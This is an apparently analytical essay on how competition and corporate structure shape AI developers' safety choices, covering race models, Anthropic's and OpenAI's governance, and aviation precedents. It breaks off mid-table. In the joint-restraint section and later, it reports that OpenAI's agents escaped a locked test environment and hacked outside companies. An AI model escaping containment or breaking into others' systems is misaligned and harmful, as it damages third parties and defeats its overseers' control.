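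Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found the opposite. The findings differ because of what the companies learn and whether they can still react to it. A company has a reason to cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has slowed down. Developers usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this secrecy makes slowing down harder, because a company can build a large lead before anyone notices. Faster detection can also backfire when companies trust each other only moderately, since each may wait for the other to stop first.

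*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry shifts resources towards speed as more companies enter. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, from reaching its goal. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

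Competition can push developers to launch sooner, but according to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, it can also lead a company to delay its launch so that it can learn from its rivals' mistakes. Delay would appeal to a developer when customers switch easily and a first release reveals dangers that testing missed, but not when the first company to launch keeps its customers.

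### Vehicle inspections in New York

Race models can't show how strongly real companies respond to competition, because their results follow from their assumptions. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI systems, too few for a statistical study. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied a much larger group of competitors, 11,423 garages that test car emissions in New York State.

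The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can still compete by passing cars that should fail, for example by clearing a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test. This is illegal, but failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and repairs are worth far more to the garage than the test fee.

The study covered 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model. Only 7% of cars fail, so with each additional garage, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

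Areas with many stations might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as mechanics teaching each other how to cheat. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a police department or a utility. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. The effect of competition was also larger for older cars, whose results are easier to manipulate, and new garages responded to it more strongly than established ones.

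The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because motorists wanted a lenient test, whereas most buyers of an AI system want it to be reliable. The comparison fits better for dangers that fall on people other than the customer.

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a motorist choosing a garage to inspect their car. An evaluator that fails too many models may lose the next contract. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and Accenture could put that income at risk by issuing an unfavorable report. When Illinois begins to require yearly audits in 2028, its regulators could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose.

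### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have long argued that competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes Anthropic's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and calls this a race to the top. If a careful developer attracts customers and researchers, its rivals will have to copy its practices to keep up.

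A race to the top requires that outsiders can see the safety practice and that enough of them care about it to cover its cost. In the example from the adoption condition, testing costs $200 million and brings in $20 million of extra business. That extra business would have to grow tenfold, or the losses that testing prevents would have to cover the remaining $180 million. Copying the practice must also cost rivals less than losing the business.

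Once every developer has adopted a safety practice, customers no longer have a reason to prefer the one that started it, so that developer has to recover its costs before the others catch up. But a company that then drops the practice stands out, which may discourage companies from dropping it. The competitive incentive is therefore strongest for practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a safety framework, and weakest for practices such as six weeks of extra testing that nobody outside the company can observe.

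Developers sometimes copy each other's safety practices. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI soon promised the same. Frontier safety frameworks had already spread through the industry. But OpenAI had other reasons to accept evaluators, since its agents had broken into outside companies that July and new laws seemed likely. Most frameworks are also vaguely worded, which suggests that companies adopted them more readily than they restrained themselves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that evidence was limited on how well the safety measures common to leading developers work in the long term.

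The case for a race to the top would be much stronger if a developer had delayed a model for safety, won customers because of it, and then seen a rival do the same. Anthropic's growth is little help as evidence, because it is not clear why customers chose the company. Amodei himself now thinks that competing on safety is not enough. In his September essay, he argues that developers must also slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up.

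### Why developers ask for joint restraint

When one company slows down alone, the others keep racing. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company's restraint because, in their model, rivals also slow down if the commitment is believable. However, some frontier safety frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards if a rival moves first, which could make its commitment less believable.

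Companies sometimes pause development even when their competitors don't, usually when the danger already affects them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In terms of the adoption condition, the harm was no longer distant or uncertain, and OpenAI's reputation was suffering.

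A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included senior executives, and they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Signing such a letter requires little of a company, because it commits nobody to slow down until the tools exist and others agree to use them.

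According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei's September essay went further, proposing to place evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading developer and to have developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress. The third step was to seek agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause. He thought regulation covering all the leading American developers would work best, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

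In a second essay in November, Amodei described a possible law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

Anthropic had another reason to prefer joint rules once it decided to sell shares to the public. Its new shareholders would lose much less if every developer were limited than if Anthropic alone slowed down.

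On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it might make development safer but would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

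A limit on speed would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. A data centre used to train a new model looks much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, which makes Amodei's first step important for the other two.

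### Antitrust law and the charge of regulatory capture

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If the largest developers agreed to release better models more slowly, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might view the agreement much like a cartel that limits output. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver. Even the accord's promise of regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

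Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Under a law on cooperative research, American authorities judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers work together on safety research, which would not require them to agree on a pace of development. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual insurer and police each other through it. Neither proposal would stop a company from launching early, although an insurer could charge it a higher premium.

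Critics suspect the developers want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules Anthropic favours. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually comes about in this way.

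In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to list its shares. A slowdown would help whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect, because rivals would find it harder to catch up.

A developer's request for joint rules is very weak evidence of its motives, so these criticisms do not show that the developers are insincere. In Gan's model, a common rule more than triples each company's expected payoff because it makes the company much more likely to survive. A developer that cared only about profit would therefore ask for joint rules, as would one that feared a catastrophe or wanted to keep out newcomers.

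The details of a proposal help show whether a developer mainly wants protection from competition. Such a developer would prefer expensive duties for companies of every size and private meetings between the largest. California's law already exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, which weakens the claim that safety rules must drive out newcomers. An antitrust waiver could likewise cover only safety standards and the pace of research, keep price agreements illegal, and require a regulator to attend the companies' meetings.

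## Ownership and control structures meant to protect long-term aims

Joint rules need the agreement of rivals or a government, but a developer can decide on its own who owns it, who votes, and what its directors must take into account. It can stay private, give its founders extra votes, or write a public purpose into its charter, the document that sets a company's basic rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have each combined some of these protections.

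### What each protection can block

A private company has no daily share price and no quarterly results to publish. It also chooses its investors, so a hostile fund can't buy its shares on an exchange and demand spending cuts. But those investors may hold seats on its board, and it has to impress new ones whenever it needs money. A private company publishes less about itself, so it can more easily skip a safety test without outsiders noticing.

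Shares with extra votes let founders sell most of a company and still run it. The founders can defeat a takeover bid or a hedge fund's board candidates even if every other shareholder votes against them. In Stein's model, managers care about today's share price partly because a takeover could force them to sell, so extra votes should make them more patient. Extra votes don't prevent customers from leaving or the share price from falling, and they don't help if the founders want quick results.

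A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. By contrast, directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what he would do with the network. Few listed companies have this form, and those that do, such as the glasses maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

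In the adoption condition, private ownership and founder votes can raise β, the value a company puts on the future, but they don't change s, the share of the harm the company bears. Only the public purpose addresses the externality, because directors who follow it count harm to outsiders even when no court would make the company pay for it.

### Anthropic's share classes and trust

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the company described five classes of shares.

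| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
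| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic did not think this duty was enough because, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for it.

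Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times). The trust also receives advance notice of some major board decisions, Anthropic's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

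The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot choose alone. Of the seven seats, the trust fills three by itself and the shareholders fill three, with the founders casting 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reported that appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, is a member of the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust can elect most of the board, according to a Reuters report on KSL.

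The trust was also slow to use its power. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, it was due to gain the right to choose most of the board by 2025. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The founders' special share was added to the prospectus after the first of seven drafts, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and if they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares. The share has no expiry date, but the founders' control begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. A founder can lose their place by leaving or by selling too many shares, so each has a reason to keep a large stake.

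The founders need that share to keep control because together they own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, the stake would lose about $1.5 billion in value, while the founders' voting power would stay the same.

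Employees' special shares matter mainly in a dispute. Anthropic planned to use them as a tie-breaker on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Before the listing, a critic objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. If thezvi is right, outside investors can no longer overrule or abolish it without the founders, but many of the employees whose votes would count also own valuable shares.

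Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and that this "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". The warning covers even safety measures that would never pay for themselves. But companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular sacrifice.

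### Who could stop a six-week delay?

Suppose Anthropic's safety team asks for six more weeks of testing before a release, and the delay would cost $300 million. The executives would decide, and by their own account they have made a similar choice before. In a November 2026 post reproduced in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

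If the executives delay a launch, investors can do little to stop them. They can sell their shares, which lowers the price, but they can't outvote the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that the structure also makes an unwanted takeover harder. The board could order a launch or dismiss the chief executive, but the founders' votes elect three of the seven directors and the trust fills three more seats.

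Imposing a delay on executives who want to launch is harder. The trust can't order one, and it can't dismiss the chief executive, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. It would have to persuade the directors or replace them. If the three directors elected by shareholders supported the launch, the trust would need the votes of all four others, but it can freely replace only three of them, so the seventh director would have the deciding vote. Replacing directors could also take longer than the six weeks in dispute.

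Under Delaware law, shareholders with 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue the board for failing to balance its duties, according to SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many funds could meet the requirement. A fund could argue that the board gave too little weight to profit by delaying a launch, or to humanity by rushing one.

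Neither claim is likely to succeed. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, courts defer to decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. People outside the company can't sue over the balancing duty, though someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary liability claim. Large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees but have little reason to do so when the trustees allow a profitable launch.

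Anthropic's structure therefore protects leaders who want to be careful from investors who don't, but it does much less to make the leaders careful. That may be enough while the founders take the risks seriously, but most of the protection then depends on seven people and the information they receive.

### OpenAI's foundation and its postponed listing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. It capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost the struggle that followed. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried customers and investors at the time that the same could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

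In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the plan, a safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety questions.

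On paper, this is a stronger protection in the six-week case than anything Anthropic's trust has, because the committee could stop the launch itself without first replacing any directors. But the committee may not be very independent, since nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at the time of the conversion. The foundation also owns a large stake that funds its charitable work and would lose value if delays hurt the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no stake.

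Altman defended the arrangement in September 2026, when he confirmed that OpenAI would not go public that year. He said the company had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this one, when it might have to make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given everything happening with safety. He said OpenAI still had to work out what safety would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate, and that he was happy to do that as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

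Altman did not explain, in the remarks Raj quoted, why waiting too long would also be bad for the world. One possible reason is that a listing would let ordinary people own part of the company and require it to publish its accounts.

Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. In June, before its agents broke into other companies, OpenAI was already leaning towards postponing the listing. Ma noted that a top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and quickly tumbled. A company that expected a poor price would also have wanted to wait.

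### Pressure from private investors and suppliers

Private investors can be as impatient as public ones. Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to perform poorly and one or two to pay for the rest. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, this gives them an incentive to encourage risky strategies, and they often have board seats that let them do so.

A funding round also resembles an earnings date, because investors set a new price for the company. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If news of a delay temporarily lowered that valuation by 5%, OpenAI would have to give the new investors about 2.26% of the company instead of 2.14%, costing existing owners roughly $1.5 billion. They would lose far more if the round failed and the company could not pay its bills. But funding rounds happen less often than quarterly reports, and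 a private company can sometimes choose when to hold one.

Spending commitments create pressure under any form of ownership. Anthropic had promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power by the time it listed. The $131.7 billion it held at the end of June and the $107 billion raised around the listing would together cover roughly a quarter of that. The rest has to come from customers, new shareholders or lenders. Amodei has said the company would like to borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times. Lenders expect repayment on time regardless of what a company's charter says.

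Some of the suppliers are also investors. The Legal 500 reported that in 2026 Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion. Non-voting shares limit business partners' formal power, but a supplier can have influence without votes. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers.

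On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that the money would make Anthropic more independent. He promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Cash makes a six-week delay easier to survive, but it helps less if the company has already committed to spending several times what it raised.

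### Evidence from private companies

The best-known evidence that private ownership reduces short-termism comes from *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist. It compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets each year and the listed ones less than 4%. Private companies also responded more strongly to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react sharply to earnings news. This is what one would expect if pressure to meet earnings targets held listed companies back.

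However, in a 2021 study of American tax returns, Naomi Feldman and colleagues found the opposite. Listed companies invested more than similar private ones, particularly in research, and companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. In any case, most of the private companies that Asker and colleagues studied had a few owners, often the managers themselves, and so have little in common with OpenAI, which depends on outside investors for tens of billions of dollars.

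Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injury rates at American workplaces fell and stayed lower after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Rates did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private. New owners change many things at once, but this comparison suggests that leaving the stock market was part of the reason for the fall.

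*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2020) compared greenhouse gas emissions from listed and private companies between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties. Private companies backed by investment funds were no different from listed companies.

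These results fit the distinction between short-termism and externalities. An injured worker costs the employer money through insurance, lost time and staff turnover, so a more patient owner gains by preventing injuries. Greenhouse gases mostly harm other people, so even a patient fund has little reason to cut them if it wants a high return. If the same holds for AI, a private developer with outside investors would do more than a listed one to prevent faults that annoy customers, but not much more to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm others.

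### Evidence on founder control

Companies with unequal voting rights seem to face less short-term pressure. Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu reported in 2016 that such companies in the United States also had faster-growing sales and spent more on research. When these companies gave all their shares equal votes, the pressure increased and growth opportunities declined. But the companies chose when to make the change, and some may have done so because their best opportunities had passed.

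The benefits of unequal voting rights appear to fade over time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but have lower ones within about a decade. A founder's judgement may become less valuable as the company matures, while shareholders still can't replace the founder. Many governance experts therefore recommend that extra votes expire after a fixed number of years, but Anthropic's do not expire.

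When Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015, it held a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental standards. Its founders had no extra voting power, and its charter stated no public purpose. In 2017, after the shares had fallen well below their listing price, a hedge fund publicly demanded lower costs and other investment funds bought large stakes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff within about two months. Etsy let its certificate lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation, as it would have had to do to keep it.

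Investors can quickly change a company whose social aims have no legal protection, as they did at Etsy. But Etsy's share price rose strongly afterwards, so the cuts may not have been short-termist. From the shareholders' point of view, the old management may have been spending too much.

Meta illustrates the risk of relying on founder control to protect safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the company's votes, so shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings could not force it to act, and for years it resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Founder control removes outside shareholders' pressure both for and against safety, so its effect on safety depends on what the founder wants.

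It isn't clear that resisting was a mistake even in purely financial terms, because nobody outside Meta knows how much stricter protections would have cost. Zuckerberg still controls the company. According to The Legal 500, Meta announced in October 2026 that it would issue new non-voting shares, which helps preserve his voting majority, and a stockholder soon challenged the plan in court.

### Does a public purpose change what directors do?

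Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed Anthropic's structure with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. He has also studied what directors do when the law lets them consider people other than shareholders. More than 30 American states passed such laws, mostly in the 1980s. Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity funds under these laws. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but very rarely negotiated protections for employees or local communities.

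Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public good, while directors of an ordinary corporation are only permitted to. But the difference may be small in practice, since no outsider can enforce the duty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that some scholars consider the form almost redundant, because courts would usually defer to an ordinary board that gave up some profit for the public good.

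A purpose as broad as Anthropic's is also hard to measure, so both a cautious decision and a hasty one can satisfy the charter. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley often sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A leader with that belief could honestly decide that launching sooner serves the mission, since a delay would postpone medical discoveries or let a less careful rival take the lead.

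Anthropic can point to decisions that cost it money. It gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and it told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when a critic questioned the company's record, Amodei also cited its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its strict filters on questions about biology. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were expensive but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

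These decisions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some revenue. They are weaker evidence that the ownership structure works, because the same founders might have made the same choices in an ordinary company. Anthropic made most of these decisions while it was private and growing very fast, and Kreps expects the main test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. If the trust's directors held back a launch that the founders wanted, that would be clearer evidence that the structure works.

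Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's are the only companies that have ever given people charged with protecting their mission the power to override investors, according to a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter that Fortune (2026) reported on. At Ben & Jerry's, the arrangement ended in what Fortune called "spectacular failure". Fried does not think OpenAI's conversion solved the underlying problem.

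Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that overseers need the power to make binding decisions, standards that the company can't change for convenience, and a duty to publish their reasoning. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in promoting the kind of board they sit on, but their advice addresses a real gap at Anthropic. The company could let the trust block a release when a model fails tests agreed in advance, and require the trustees to publish their reasons. The trustees would then need their own technical staff, because a veto is of little use if their only information about a model comes from executives who want to launch it.

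Another option is to make abandoning the mission expensive for investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a proposed type of cheap loan that turns into shares if a company drops its social commitments. This would shrink the other shareholders' stakes, so they would have a financial reason to defend the commitments. It would be difficult to find people willing to lend cheaply to a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars, and to write a test for "dropping the commitments" that a court could apply.

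## Aviation: safety practices before and after crashes

It is too early to know how AI developers' charters and trusts would hold up in a disaster. Airlines have been through many disasters, and for more than sixty years some of them have adopted safety practices that no law required. Comparing the dates of those practices with the dates of crashes gives an idea of how often companies acted before a crash.

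| Practice | Crash that came before American action | Early voluntary use | Who paid | American legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reporting | TWA 514, 1974 | United Airlines, by 1974 | Airlines; government from 1976 | None for the national scheme |
| Ground-proximity warning | Eastern 401, 1972; TWA 514, 1974 | Several airlines after Eastern 401 | Airlines | From December 1975 |
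| Enhanced ground-proximity warning | American 965, 1995 | British Airways, United and American, 1996 | Airlines | Rule in 2000, older aircraft by 2005 |
| Crew training | Tenerife, 1977; United 173, 1978 | KLM, late 1970s; United, 1981 | Airlines | From March 1998 |
| Routine analysis of flight data | None in particular | A predecessor of British Airways, 1962 | Airlines; government bought some equipment from 1995 | None |
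| Joint safety team | ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, 1996 | 1997 | Government and industry | None |

### Incident reporting after TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and their chart did not show the altitude limits clearly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

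United had recently set up an anonymous reporting programme, so its own pilots heard about the trap. It also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. But there was no accepted way to warn other airlines' pilots quickly, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). United had adopted a good safety practice before any disaster forced it to, but the people who most needed the warning were flying with a competitor. The FAA had less excuse, because it had known for several years that the terminology confused pilots, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*.

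The FAA announced a national reporting scheme in May 1975, and NASA began to run it in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA receives the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter. The FAA doesn't use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to admit their mistakes.

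The scheme now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the crashes these alerts prevented. Still, pilots probably would not have sent in 2.3 million reports if they thought the FAA would use them as evidence.

### Warning systems and crew training

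A ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Airlines began to install it voluntarily after Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in Florida in December 1972 (Young, 2025, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). The FAA made it mandatory in December 1974, less than three weeks after the TWA crash. According to an FAA notice, the airlines' trade association then asked for up to six more months to comply, blaming delays in certification and delivery.

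In the mid-1990s, the manufacturer AlliedSignal developed an enhanced warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain. It gives about a minute's warning instead of 15 seconds. American Airlines at first declined to buy it, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*. In December 1995, an American Airlines crew flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The airline then placed a $20 million order and planned to equip all 635 of its aircraft by mid-1999, FlightGlobal reported.

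The order was cheap relative to the cost of losing an airliner, which a government contractor put at $150 million. It was worth making if it had at least a 13% chance of preventing one such loss. The crash didn't change that calculation much, but it probably made American's managers take the risk more seriously.

Other airlines acted without a crash of their own. Fitzsimmons reported that British Airways and United were ahead of American in testing the system, and members of the trade association agreed to install it before the FAA had formally proposed a rule. Lopez estimated that fitting it across the American fleet would cost $600 million or more. Aviation Week's *U.S. airlines get jump on ground proximity warning rule* reported the American transport secretary's statement that the programme would start up to a year sooner than if the government had acted alone. That head start was valuable,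 but the airlines already knew the rule was coming, much as OpenAI knew about the Illinois bill when it published its governance framework.

Crew training took longer to become law. In March 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife without clearance, after dismissing a colleague's doubt about whether the runway was free. His aircraft hit another Boeing 747 and 583 people died, still the most in any aviation accident. In December 1978, United Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. Investigators blamed the captain for not listening to his junior colleagues and the flight engineer for not speaking up firmly enough.

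United began the first comprehensive American programme in crew resource management in 1981, two years after a NASA workshop on the subject. The training teaches captains to listen and junior crew members to question orders. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, some pilots dismissed it as "charm school". KLM had introduced similar training in the late 1970s, based on research that Elwin Edwards published in 1972, five years before the Tenerife crash.

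The training did not become mandatory for all American airlines until March 1998, nearly twenty years after the Portland crash. *Human Factors* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, examined 169 accidents at the major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in roughly a third of those the crew had failed to apply the principles of crew resource management. Helmreich and colleagues doubt that anyone can ever measure the training's effect on crashes, because crashes are too rare and the programmes too varied. They relied instead on observers in the cockpit, who saw crews' behaviour improve when airlines repeated the training and included simulator practice.

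### Flight data and the joint safety team

Airlines can also look for danger in flights that end normally. In routine flight-data analysis, a computer compares recordings from each flight with set limits, such as how fast the aircraft may descend before landing. One airline found that its pilots descended too steeply towards one American runway much more often than elsewhere. It told the FAA, which changed the approach.

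A predecessor of British Airways began to analyse routine flights in 1962, and TWA began to do so on a limited scale later that decade. By late 1997, about 33 foreign airlines had such programmes but only four American ones did, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997). The report's figures help explain why airlines would adopt the practice without a disaster or a law.

| For 50 aircraft, per year | Amount |
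|---|---|
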